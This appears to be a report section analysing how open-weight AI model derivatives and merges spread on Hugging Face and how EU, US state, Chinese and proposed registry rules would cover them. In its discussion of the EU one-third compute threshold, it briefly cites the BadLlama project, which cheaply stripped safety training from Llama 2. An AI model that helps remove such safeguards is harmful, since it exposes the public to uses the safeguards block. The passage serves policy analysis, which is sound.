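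Redirection also makes popular parents more popular, because the more children a model has, the more often a newcomer picks one of them and moves up to the parent. Krapivsky and Redner show that this is equivalent to preferential attachment and gives the number of children a power-law tail with exponent 1 + 1/r. That exponent is at least 2, and the measured value is slightly lower, at 1.92, so redirection alone does not fully fit. Recorded links cannot show whether developers started from the parent or only named it, since both would produce the same tree.

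The size law depends on large lineages growing faster, and a star-shaped tree does not explain why they would. Under redirection, they grow faster because every derivative leads some developers back to the root. If developers instead choose the root only because its maker is famous, existing derivatives do not attract new ones, and a lineage with 1,000 members need not grow faster than one with ten. The trees would have the same star shape, but the lineage sizes would no longer have to follow the Yule-Simon distribution.

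## Merged models with more than one parent

Redirection, like the Yule process, gives every derivative exactly one parent, but merged models can have parents in several lineages. Although merges are only about 2 per cent of recorded derivatives, they can make the ecosystem look far more concentrated than it is by connecting otherwise separate family trees.

### How merging works

Suppose one weight in a base model is 0.50. A developer fine-tunes the model to write code, which raises this weight to 0.58. Another developer fine-tunes the same base model to answer medical questions, which lowers the weight to 0.46. A simple merge of the two fine-tuned models averages each weight, so this one becomes 0.52.

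The parents need not count equally. If the parents' weights are W₁, W₂ and so on, and their shares λ₁, λ₂ and so on add up to one, the merged weights are

W = λ₁W₁ + λ₂W₂ + …

If W₀ is the base model that all the parents come from, this is the same as

W = W₀ + λ₁(W₁ − W₀) + λ₂(W₂ − W₀) + …

A merge therefore keeps the base and adds a weighted average of the changes that fine-tuning made. In the example, the changes are +0.08 and −0.04, and their average is +0.02. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts merging with an ensemble, which runs several models and combines their predictions. A merged model takes no more compute to run than one of its parents.

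Averaging only makes sense if weights in the same position do similar jobs. Two networks trained separately may learn the same things with their neurons in a different order, and averaging them would mix unrelated weights. Horwitz and colleagues explain that fine-tuning changes weights so little that a derivative mostly keeps its parent's order. *Model Merging* (2026) therefore requires a shared base model, and uses 27 fine-tunes of Mistral-7B in its experiments.

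Two merges of the same parents can be quite different. *Adapting Language-Specific LLMs to a Reasoning Model in One Day* (2025) gives two recipes for combining a DeepSeek reasoning model with the team's own fine-tune. Both recipes use Llama-3.1-70B as the base, but the DeepSeek model has a quarter of the total weighting in one and three quarters in the other.

Some merges involve no averaging. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) uses the "passthrough" method, in which the merged model takes some layers from one parent and the rest from the other, all unchanged. One of the paper's merges combines Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B.

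### Merges within a lineage and between lineages

That last merge has no single place in a family tree, because it is a child of Qwen2.5-7B through one parent link and a grandchild through the other. But both parents belong to the same lineage, so merges like this do not affect the size law.

The Yule process has no event for a merge between lineages, which Laufer and colleagues compare to "marrying families". Lineages in the process can gain members but can't join each other.

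Averaging requires a shared base, so many of the links between lineages probably come from models that combine their parents in another way. Wei and colleagues give the example of Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B, which can process images as well as text. Its parents include an image encoder from Google and the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The encoder turns a picture into numbers that the language model can process, so the two sets of weights remain separate. Wei and colleagues' network records this as a merge too. Hugging Face lets uploaders indicate a merge by listing several base models, however they were combined. Eagle2.5-8B is still a derivative of both parents, because it contains weights from both.

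### The largest connected component

A connected component is a set of models joined by parent links, either directly or through other models. Without merges between lineages, every component would be a single lineage. In Wei and colleagues' network, the largest component has 299,490 models, or 43.7 per cent of the total, although only 14,455 of the network's 653,042 derivatives are merges.

Counting links shows how far the network is from a set of separate trees. A tree with *n* models has *n* − 1 links, because every model except the root has one parent, and any links beyond that number are surplus.

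| | Models | Links | Links if all were trees | Surplus links |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Largest component | 299,490 | 324,020 | 299,489 | 24,531 |
| Other 29,361 components | 385,649 | 358,765 | 356,288 | 2,477 |
| Whole network | 685,139 | 682,785 | 655,777 | 27,008 |

About 4 per cent of the links are surplus, and nine tenths of those are in the largest component. Any component that is not a tree has at least one surplus link, so at least 26,884 of the smaller components, or 92 per cent, are trees.

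A surplus link can connect models within the same lineage. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) merged up to twelve public fine-tunes of the same base model at a time. A merge with twelve parents has eleven surplus links, even if all its parents come from one root.

The number of roots gives a better idea of how much joining has taken place. The network has 32,097 roots, so it would have 32,097 separate trees if every derivative had one parent. It has 29,362 components, a reduction that requires only 2,735 links between trees that were not yet connected. There may be more links between lineages, because any further link between two connected lineages counts as surplus.

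### Why a component is not a lineage

Two models in the same component may have no common ancestor, whereas two members of a lineage always do. If one developer combines an image encoder with a Llama model and another combines the same encoder with a Qwen model, all the derivatives in the Llama and Qwen lineages are then in one component. Most of them have no weights from the other family, and a flaw in the Llama model would not affect the Qwen derivatives.

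The largest component includes Google's BERT, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B, which are three separate roots. It could contain up to 2,736 lineages if all 2,735 joining links are inside it. Its 43.7 per cent share is therefore not evidence of a dominant first lineage, though it is not far from the 30 per cent that Simon's model predicts for such a lineage.

The share can also change suddenly for reasons that have little to do with concentration. If one lineage has 100,000 models and another has 150,000, a single merge between them creates a component of 250,001 models, even though each root gains only one descendant.

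A giant component of connected lineages can form with very few merges when lineages differ greatly in size. Suppose that two randomly chosen models belong to the same lineage with probability *H*, and that *M* merges each combine two randomly chosen models. A lineage reached through one merge then has about 2*MH* other merges on average. If this number is greater than one, the connections keep spreading and a giant component forms. In Laufer and colleagues' data, the chance that two fine-tunes share a parent is one in 152. With that value for *H*, about 76 merges would be enough. If 32,097 lineages were the same size, it would take about 16,000.

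### Whether merges could join nearly all models

Laufer and colleagues suggest that, as merging becomes more popular, the network may go through a "phase transition" that leaves nearly all models in one component. Something like this has partly happened, but the largest component still contains less than half of the network. It contains only 12 per cent of all models on Hugging Face, because most models have no recorded parent or derivative.

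The largest component is also smaller than it would be if developers chose the parents of merges at random. The network has 29,743 more parent links than derivatives, so if only merges have more than one parent, the average merge has about three. If those parents were chosen at random from the whole network, and lineage sizes followed Simon's distribution with α at 0.094, the largest component would contain about 86 per cent of the models, roughly twice the actual share.

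Two things probably limit how much merging connects separate lineages. Developers can usually average only models with the same base, so many merges stay within a lineage. Merging is also uncommon outside language models. Horwitz and colleagues found it about 35 times more common among language models than among vision models. In their map of 63,000 heavily downloaded models, the image generator Flux and its derivatives formed a large component of their own. More merges of the same kinds would add many links within already connected lineages but do little to connect the rest.

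It is also unclear whether merging is becoming more popular. *Arcee's MergeKit* (2024), which introduced a widely used merging tool, reported that people had made thousands of merges with it. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* has since described merging as a mainstream part of language-model development. But in the sample of most downloaded models in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, merged models' share of downloads fell from 3.8 per cent in 2023 to 1.4 per cent in 2024 and 1.3 per cent in 2025.

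The two findings may be compatible. A company can merge several of its own unpublished versions and release only the result, which then looks like an ordinary fine-tune or a new root. Merging could therefore become routine inside companies without adding any links to the public network. The number of new merges could also rise while their share of downloads falls, because downloads measure use.

Counts of merges are no more conclusive. Ajibode and colleagues found 13,641 merged language models in January 2025. Wei and colleagues found only slightly more among models of every kind 13 months later, when the platform had more than doubled in size. But Ajibode and colleagues identified merges partly by words such as "merged" and "fusion" in tags and model names. Developers also call a fine-tune "merged" when they have combined its adapter with its base model, though it has only one parent.

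A better test would be to calculate, within one dataset, the share of each month's new derivatives that list parents from different lineages. Even this might overstate how common merging is, because merges may be better documented than other derivatives. According to Horwitz and colleagues, popular merging tools typically record the parents on the model card.

### Three ways to count a merge

Measuring the size of each lineage requires deciding where to count merges between lineages. For example, lineage A might have six language models and lineage B three image encoders. If a developer combines one model from each, and two other people each fine-tune the result, there are twelve models, three of which descend from both roots.

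| How to count the merge and its two fine-tunes | Size of A | Size of B | Sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| In A only | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| In B only | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Half in each | 7.5 | 4.5 | 12 |
| In both | 9 | 6 | 15 |

Depending on the method, A is anywhere from the same size as B to three times as large. Treating the connected component as a lineage would instead give a single group of twelve.

Assigning each merge to one parent keeps lineage sizes as whole numbers that add up correctly. Laufer and colleagues keep the first parent listed, but the order may mean nothing, and an uploader could move three models from A to B by swapping two names. Choosing the more popular parent is less arbitrary but favours lineages that are already large. Choosing one of the parents at random would be better for testing Simon's model. If developers pick parents at random from all models, a lineage's chance of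 gaining the merge then stays proportional to its size, as Simon's model requires.

Splitting a merge among its parents' lineages also keeps the total correct, but the shares have to be chosen. If the merge is an average of the parents' weights, the shares in the recipe are a natural choice. When the recipe is not public, *modelDNA* estimates them by sampling weights from the merge and its parents and finding the mixture that best reproduces the merge. The choice is harder for Eagle2.5-8B. Its image encoder has about 400 million parameters and its language model about 7 billion, so a split by parameters would give the encoder's lineage only about a twentieth of the model, even though Eagle2.5-8B could not process images without the encoder. Splitting can also give lineages fractional sizes, but the Yule-Simon distribution applies only to whole numbers.

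Of the three methods, only counting a merge in every parent's lineage gives each root all its descendants. It suits questions about influence or risk, since a merge may inherit a flaw from any parent, and the parents' licences may conflict. Horwitz and colleagues measure a model's impact this way, adding the downloads of all its descendants to its own, so the downloads of a merge with two parents count towards both.

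Double counting merged models makes the largest lineages look larger. Wei and colleagues' network has about four extra parent links for every 100 models, after adding the estimated 35,000 roots that nobody has built on. If every extra link led to a different lineage, Simon's ρ would fall from 1.10 to about 1.06. The tail exponent would fall only from 2.10 to 2.06, but the top 1 per cent of lineages would have about 78 per cent of all memberships instead of 65. The real effect must be smaller, because many merges have all their parents in one lineage.

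## What current laws and registry proposals ask of open-weight models

A regulator who wanted to measure lineages would first need developers to report their models. Current laws require reports from few developers who publish open weights and from almost nobody who modifies an existing model. In the European Union, California and New York, the duty to report depends mainly on how much computing power went into training. In China, it depends on whether somebody offers the model to the public as a service. None of these duties depends on how many derivatives a model has.

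### Notification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single calculations, such as multiplications) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The total number of operations used in training is the model's training compute.

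The provider is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, including by offering it for download. The provider must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy, but does not have to register the model. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sees the technical documentation only if it asks.

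Notification begins with models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model that is as capable or influential as the most advanced ones. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue in the notification that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. Article 52 of the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, which is the closest thing the EU has to a registry of models. (The Act also has a database of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in education or law enforcement, but it lists finished systems according to their use.)

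A provider that releases a model as open source does not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and a foreign provider does not need a representative in the EU. Both still need a training summary and a copyright policy. To qualify for these exemptions, a provider must publish the weights and let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without paying. Some open-weight models probably don't qualify. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, for example, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. The exemptions never cover models with systemic risk, whose providers must notify the Commission even if the weights are public.

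These obligations began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change the rules on notification and open-source models. Those rules are in Articles 51 to 55, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends Articles 50 and 56 but none in between. The compute threshold may still change, since LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of it among the Commission's plans for the year.

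The 2026 regulation added a ban that affects some derivatives without requiring anyone to register them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the changes, the ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Nobody may put an AI system on the EU market that is intended to produce intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that lack adequate safeguards and could foreseeably produce such images without "significant technical modification". If someone fine-tunes an ordinary image generator for that purpose, the generator's developer is therefore unlikely to have broken the rule, but a person who offers the fine-tuned model as a working system could be breaking it.

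### The one-third threshold for modified models

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat someone who fine-tunes another developer's model as the provider of a new model if the fine-tuning uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. The new provider has to document only the changes and the new training data. If the modified model meets the conditions for systemic risk, the provider must also notify the Commission.

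Modifiers often don't know how much compute it took to train the original model. If they can't estimate it either, they should use a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model, according to the law firm Freshfields.

The threshold applies only when someone other than the original provider fine-tunes a model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that a provider's fine-tuning of its own model never creates a new one, however much compute it takes. Qwen2.5-7B and Alibaba's fine-tune of it, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, would therefore count as one model under the guidelines, although Hugging Face lists them as parent and child.

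A typical fine-tune is nowhere near the threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Qwen2.5-7B has about 7.6 billion parameters, and Alibaba trained it on about 18 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about

6 × (7.6 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 8.2 × 10^23

operations, and a third of that is 2.7 × 10^23. Suppose a developer now fine-tunes all the weights on 100,000 medical questions with answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and goes through the whole set three times. That is 300 million tokens, which takes

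6 × (7.6 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.4 × 10^19

operations, or about one 20,000th of the threshold. A chip that does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would finish the fine-tune in less than ten hours. It would need almost 22 years to reach the threshold.

Both calculations use the same number of parameters, so the comparison depends only on the number of tokens. The developer would have to train on six trillion tokens, a third as many as Alibaba used. Training an adapter takes somewhat less compute than training all the weights, and quantizing or averaging models takes hardly any. Very few of the derivatives on Hugging Face can have used enough compute to make their uploaders providers.

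However, compute is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. McKernon and colleagues point to BadLlama, a project that cheaply removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2. Someone who did the same to a model with systemic risk would use far less compute than the one-third threshold and would not have to notify anyone under the guidelines. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the Commission says it will assess individual cases, so it could in principle treat such a model differently.

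The example also shows that training compute is a poor guide to the size of a lineage. Qwen2.5-7B needed about a twelfth of the compute that triggers notification, yet its Instruct version was among the 50 most fine-tuned base models that Bhandari and colleagues studied. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B is above the notification threshold. McKernon and colleagues put its training data at 16 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.9 × 10^25 operations.

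### California, New York and the federal government

California and New York regulate the developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. That threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about 120 times the compute behind Qwen2.5-7B. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how New York overhauled its original law into one that closely follows California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026.

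Neither state requires developers to register each model. Under the bill text published by the New York State Senate, a frontier developer must post a transparency report on its website when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The report, which can be a model card, gives the release date, the intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the developer. The rule covers open-weight releases because the law defines "deploy" to include making a model available for others to modify or copy.

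New York comes closer to a registry. Large developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million, must file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the details change. According to the law firm Davis Polk, a company that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, and California has no equivalent requirement. The statement does not identify the company's models, although the department can ask for more information.

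Both states add the compute used for fine-tuning to the compute used for the original training run, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains for California. If a company uses 0.8 × 10^26 operations to train a model and another 0.3 × 10^26 to fine-tune it, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the result is a frontier model.

The laws are less clear about models fine-tuned by someone other than the original developer. If the original model took more than 10^26 operations to train, the total for every fine-tune of it also exceeds that threshold, however little computing the fine-tuner added. But New York defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power to train the model. Read literally, this excludes a hobbyist with a single chip, as the legislature probably intended.

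The same wording may leave a gap. Suppose one company publishes the weights of a model that took 0.8 × 10^26 operations, and a second company adds 0.3 × 10^26. The total exceeds the threshold, but neither company has used that much compute itself. New York's regulator could settle the question through its power to make rules under the Act.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, explicitly addressed derivatives. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it would have covered a fine-tune of a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The medical fine-tune in the example above would have fallen short of that threshold by a factor of about two million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, and a much narrower law, SB 53, took its place. The legislature acknowledged in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) that models from smaller companies may also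 come to pose catastrophic risks, and that it might then need to pass further legislation.

President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models above the same 10^26 threshold, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In December 2025, Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which opposes state AI laws that his administration considers excessive and raises the possibility of suing the states. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. Cooley notes that there was still no federal legislation on frontier models when Hochul signed the RAISE Act in March 2026. New York can accept reports made under an equivalent federal standard for safety incidents, but Davis Polk found no such standard.

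### Filing and registration in China

China regulates services more than models. According to McKernon and colleagues, China announced an algorithm registry in 2021 and expanded it over the next two years. Developers must report an algorithm within ten days of launch if it generates new content or could influence public opinion. They give their name, the algorithm's field of use and a self-assessment. The registry exists mainly to manage the effects of these algorithms on public opinion.

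Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services have required providers of public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. Applications that only call a model someone else has already filed can use a lighter procedure and register with the regulator's local office.

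China's 2023 measures on generative AI do not mention downloadable weights. They apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering such a service. A developer who only publishes weights therefore seems to have nothing to file. This exempts few of the best-known models, because companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek also run public chatbots.

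In China, a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model and offers it to the public probably needs a full filing, even if the fine-tuning took ten hours, because it runs its own service and does more than call a filed model. The EU would normally ignore the same fine-tune when deciding who is the provider of a model. But China's rules would not cover a derivative that people download and run privately, and most derivatives on Hugging Face are files for download.

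### The McKernon proposal

The national registry that McKernon, Glasser, Cheng and Hadfield proposed in 2024 would hold much more information about each model than the current laws require. A developer would have to register a model before releasing it to the public if any one of these conditions applied:

- Training took at least 10^26 operations.
- The training data came to at least 10^14 tokens.
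- The model uses at least 10^12 parameters at a time when it runs.
- Training took at least 10^23 operations, and the model either learned mainly from data on a high-risk subject or has demonstrably made it easier to cause harm in that field. The high-risk subjects include biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that can copy or improve itself.

McKernon and colleagues chose these figures as an example that would exclude every model released before 2024, and expected to revise them as training became more efficient. Llama-3.1-405B is above the EU's notification threshold but below the first three figures.

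The last condition could cover a derivative however little compute its fine-tuning took. Qwen2.5-7B took more than 10^23 operations to train, so a fine-tune of it that demonstrably helped people carry out cyberattacks would qualify. None of the current laws has such a rule. Applying it would require testing the fine-tune, though, and McKernon and colleagues considered the available tests of dangerous capabilities inadequate.

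Developers would report the number of parameters and the training compute to within 10 per cent, and the amount of training data to within 5 per cent. They would also state the licence and whether the weights, training data and source code are public. They would review each entry twice a year. The contents would be confidential, but anyone could look up whether a particular model was registered.

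A developer would file a full new entry for a version in an existing family only if that version exceeded the family's previous best by about 20 per cent in size, compute, training data or a dangerous capability. All members of a family would have to meet the same security requirements and be equally open. Models released more than two years after the family's first registration would have to be registered under a new family.

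It is unclear how these rules would apply to derivatives made by outsiders, because the proposal has no rule for them. A fine-tune has as many parameters as its parent, and its total compute includes the parent's training, so anyone who fine-tuned a qualifying model would create another one. If modifiers could add their models to the original developer's family, they would usually need to submit only a name. Otherwise, each might have to file a full entry for a model that barely differed from its parent.

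McKernon and colleagues expect that governments may need stricter rules for open weights than for closed models, because developers cannot take weights back once they are released. Registration before release is therefore especially useful for open weights, since that is the last point at which the developer can withhold the model. The paper also presents arguments for open release: outside researchers can examine the model more easily, regulators can check it directly, and control of AI is kept from being concentrated in a few companies. The registry would only record how open a model is, and governments would decide what to do about it.

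### Objections and replies

Small developers may struggle with even simple paperwork. McKernon and colleagues agree that frequent or detailed reports could slow innovation and would be hardest on start-ups, but argue that the thresholds exclude nearly everyone except leading companies, that developers would mostly report information they already have, and that fines would depend on a company's turnover. Their argument is convincing only while the thresholds stay high. They cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every eight or nine months. At that rate, a threshold of 10^26 would have to drop to around 5 × 10^24 within three years to keep covering equally capable models, and smaller developers would then have to register too.

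The EU's 2026 regulation postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems. Its preamble acknowledges that compliance had been a heavier burden than expected, partly because technical standards were late. Those rules require much more than registration, so the experience shows the risks of delay and complexity more than it suggests that a short registration form would be burdensome.

Anonymous uploaders are harder to regulate. The proposal requires every registered developer to be a legally recognisable entity, but a Hugging Face account does not have to reveal who runs it. Someone who publishes a model under a pseudonym has little reason to register it, and a regulator may not know whom to fine.

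McKernon and colleagues would therefore make businesses check that any qualifying model they use is registered, much as banks must verify their customers' identities. The registry would give each model a unique identifier and a digital certificate. The requirement would give companies a reason to avoid an unregistered model even if nobody could find its maker. It would not affect people who run a model at home, and McKernon and colleagues accept that prosecuting individual users would be a poor use of public money. An uploader could also falsely present an altered model as a registered one, which a regulator could detect only by technical means.

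Jurisdiction is a problem because a model published in one country is immediately available in others. To address this, the laws apply based on where a model is used as well as where its developer is. The EU's rules cover foreign companies that make models available there, and New York's cover frontier models that operate even partly in the state. Enforcement is easiest against a company with offices or customers in the jurisdiction and harder against a foreign developer that only publishes weights. The EU's open-source exemption makes it harder still, because such a developer doesn't need an EU representative unless its model has systemic risk.

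McKernon and colleagues propose that countries recognise each other's registrations, so that a developer could file only once. This would not help with a developer who refuses to register anywhere. Their proposed requirement for businesses to check models would be more useful in that case, because a government can enforce it against companies in its own territory, wherever the model comes from.

### The rules compared

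| Regime | Trigger | Who files or registers | Status of a derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | The provider notifies the Commission | Its maker becomes a provider only by using over a third of the original compute |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning | Nobody; the developer publishes a report | Probably exempt unless its maker used that much compute |
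| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same, plus revenue above $500 million for filing | The developer files a statement about itself | As in California |
| US federal law (as of March 2026) | None | Nobody | No rule |
| China, 2023 measures | A public service that could influence opinion | The service provider | Probably needs its own filing if offered as a public service |
| McKernon proposal | Any one of four thresholds for compute, data, size or high-risk capability | The developer, before release | Must register if it meets a threshold; a name may be enough within a family |

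## Which models to register when derivatives are concentrated

A regulator who wanted to cover more open-weight models than current laws do could require an entry for every derivative, for every root, for roots that took a lot of computing power to train, or for models that have become popular. The number of entries ranges from a few hundred to three quarters of a million:

| Design | Entries | Recorded derivatives reached | When the duty begins | Main blind spot |
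|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every derivative | About 750,000, plus at least 600 a day | All | On upload | Derivatives with no recorded parent |
| Every root | At least 32,100 | All, through parent links | On release | Later changes to the model |
| Roots above 10^25 operations | Fewer than 1,500 | Probably under a quarter | Before release | Small models |
| Models with over 100 direct derivatives | About 700 to 800 | About 60 per cent | After the hundredth derivative | New releases and obscure models |

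The counts in the first two rows come from the records that Wei and colleagues collected in February 2026. The other figures are estimates.

### The workload of registering every derivative

An official who spent ten minutes checking each of the 750,000 existing entries would need 125,000 hours, or about 70 years of full-time work.

Meanwhile, new models would keep arriving. Constellation Research quotes a rate of 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day for the first seven months of 2026. At that rate, checking these alone would take 30 to 35 hours a day, including weekends, which is full-time work for five or six people.

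The total for all derivatives is less certain. *Learning From the Best* counted 2,669,509 public models on 28 February, which implies growth of about 4,500 a day since Wei and colleagues' count. The platform had 2.96 million models at the end of July, an average increase of about 2,300 a day since early February, so growth seems to have slowed. If 29 per cent of new models name a parent, as in Wei and colleagues' data, the regulator would receive between 660 and 1,300 entries a day.

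Copying the platform's records automatically would avoid most of this work, but the registry would contain only what uploaders had already chosen to write. Safety testing would add new information but take much more work. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) audited 14 small language models with 12,538 prompts. Giving the same prompts to each new Qwen derivative would produce about 2.4 million answers a day to grade. Casper and colleagues list evaluating thousands of open-weight models as an unsolved technical problem.

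### Registering roots and setting a compute threshold

Registering only roots cuts the workload considerably. If new roots keep their present ratio to derivatives, people will build on about 30 to 65 of the roots released each day. But nobody knows on release day which ones, so the developer of every model trained from scratch would have to file. Hugging Face could have about 67,000 to 1.9 million such models, depending on how many of the models with no recorded parent are derivatives.

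A compute threshold avoids this problem because developers know before release how much computing power they used. It also keeps the list short. Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 prominent open language models, and probably only the largest took more than 10^25 operations to train.

The threshold misses the models that people use most, however. To reach it, a model with 10 billion parameters would need

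10^25 / (6 × 10^10) ≈ 1.7 × 10^14

tokens of training data, about nine times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen2.5-7B. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75 per cent of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. Their share of derivatives is probably at least as high, because small models are cheaper to fine-tune.

Lowering the threshold to 10^23 operations would bring in Qwen2.5-7B and many similar models. A model trained on the same amount of data would qualify with only about 930 million parameters. But no practical threshold would separate harmless fine-tunes from dangerous ones, because removing safeguards takes so little computing power (*The Open-Weight Paradox*, 2026).

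### Registering popular models

In the sample that Bhandari and colleagues studied, registering 52 base models would have reached 80 per cent of fine-tunes. In the later dataset from Laufer and colleagues, reaching the same share would have required registering at least 98 base models.

Wei and colleagues' network, which has about 61,000 parent models and 682,785 parent links, allows a rough estimate for derivatives of every kind. If their power law holds for models with at least five direct derivatives, and the most popular model has between 10,000 and 20,000, then 700 to 800 models have more than 100 direct derivatives each and together account for about 60 per cent of the links. Raising the threshold to 1,000 would leave about 80 models and a little over a third of the links.

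A download threshold would select quite different models. According to news.baeke.info (2026), which summarises Hugging Face's summer report, none of the 25 most downloaded models came out in 2026, and thirteen of them date from 2022 or earlier. The small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. It converts sentences into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings, and it cannot write text. It would be near the top of a registry based on downloads, although it poses little of the risk that regulators worry about in language models.

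Download counts are also easy to inflate, even by accident. Lambert and Brand explain that every request for a model's files counts as a download, so software that fetches the same model for each automated test adds to the total.

Registration could still provide new information about well-known models. Chae and colleagues searched the model cards of the 500 most downloaded models for terms related to safety and governance. Popularity explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in the number of these terms, so a regulator cannot assume that heavily used models are well documented.

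### How the growth model changes the advice

If the Yule process described these lineages correctly, a regulator could focus on the oldest and largest ones, because most new derivatives would keep coming from them and lineages that started later would rarely catch up.

If a regulator had followed this advice at the end of 2023 and registered every model from Mistral and Meta, its list would have covered roughly 80 per cent of new derivatives at the time, by Lambert and Brand's figures. With equal growth rates and α at 0.094, the list should still have covered about 64 per cent after the network had grown tenfold. But by February 2026 it would have covered at most 15 per cent, even if the regulator had added every model the two companies released later.

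Reviewing such a list once a year might not keep it current. Meta's share peaked only eight months after Mistral's, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 came out the following month.

A popularity threshold adds newly popular models to the register automatically, but often too late. Under the same power law, nearly half of the models that have passed 100 direct derivatives have fewer than 200, so most of their derivatives existed before the duty to register began. The threshold works better for the most popular models, which pass it early and gain thousands of derivatives afterwards. Across all models above the threshold, fewer than a fifth of direct derivatives were made before the model reached it.

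Registering even the most popular models a few weeks late could matter. *Is Open Source the Future of AI?* (2025) measured how much fine-tunes improved on their base models' benchmark scores. Progress slowed about a month after a base model's release, by which time developers seemed to have tried most of the useful approaches. If that is typical, many of the most capable derivatives appear while the base model's popularity count is still rising.

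Predicting which models will succeed would allow earlier registration, but nobody can do it reliably yet. Interconnects' *Gemma 4 and what makes an open model succeed* lists several influences. Some, such as the licence, the developer's country and the model's general performance, are known on release day, but others take longer to assess. Support in popular software can take days or weeks to stabilise, and no group systematically monitors how easy models are to fine-tune.

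Early downloads can help a regulator decide which models to register. Lambert and Brand divide a new model's downloads by those of the tenth most downloaded model of similar size at the same age. For models with 1 to 5 billion parameters, that benchmark is 24,000 downloads after a week and 1.5 million after 60 days. A regulator who used this ratio could flag a model within a week, whereas a model might take two months to reach a fixed threshold of 1.5 million downloads.

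But first-week figures can be a poor guide to later ones. MiniMax M2.1, a Chinese language model, was at 4.2 times its benchmark after a week and only 0.8 times after 90 days. Kimi K2.5, from another Chinese company, rose from 1.6 times its benchmark to 9.6 times over the same period.

The developer's past record may be a more useful guide to which models to register. Alibaba's Qwen models attracted 69 per cent of new derivatives in February 2026. Requiring Alibaba to register each new model before release would have covered most new derivatives, and the regulator would not have had to predict which model would succeed. The same rule could apply to any developer whose earlier models had passed a popularity threshold. This rule would miss a newcomer's first success, so the regulator would still need a threshold for individual models.

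### The first two weeks of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released eight models on 20 January 2025, including its reasoning model R1. Seven days later, other people had made more than 550 new models from them, according to the Hugging Face user fdaudens, who counted more than 800 by 2 February.

If the first 550 derivatives arrived at an even pace, the hundredth appeared on about 21 January. If that had triggered a duty to register within two weeks, the time the EU allows for notification, the entry would have been due on 4 February. By then there were more than 800 derivatives. Applying the threshold to each of the eight models separately would have delayed registration further.

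A duty to register within two weeks of release would have been little better, since the deadline would have been 3 February. To have an entry in place before people started making derivatives, the regulator would have had to require registration before release.

A compute threshold would probably have missed R1. DeepSeek made it by further training DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. R1's additional training would have had to use twice as much compute as V3's to reach that threshold.

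By 2 February, the original models had 2 million downloads and their derivatives had more than 6 million, so counting only downloads of the originals would have understated their reach.

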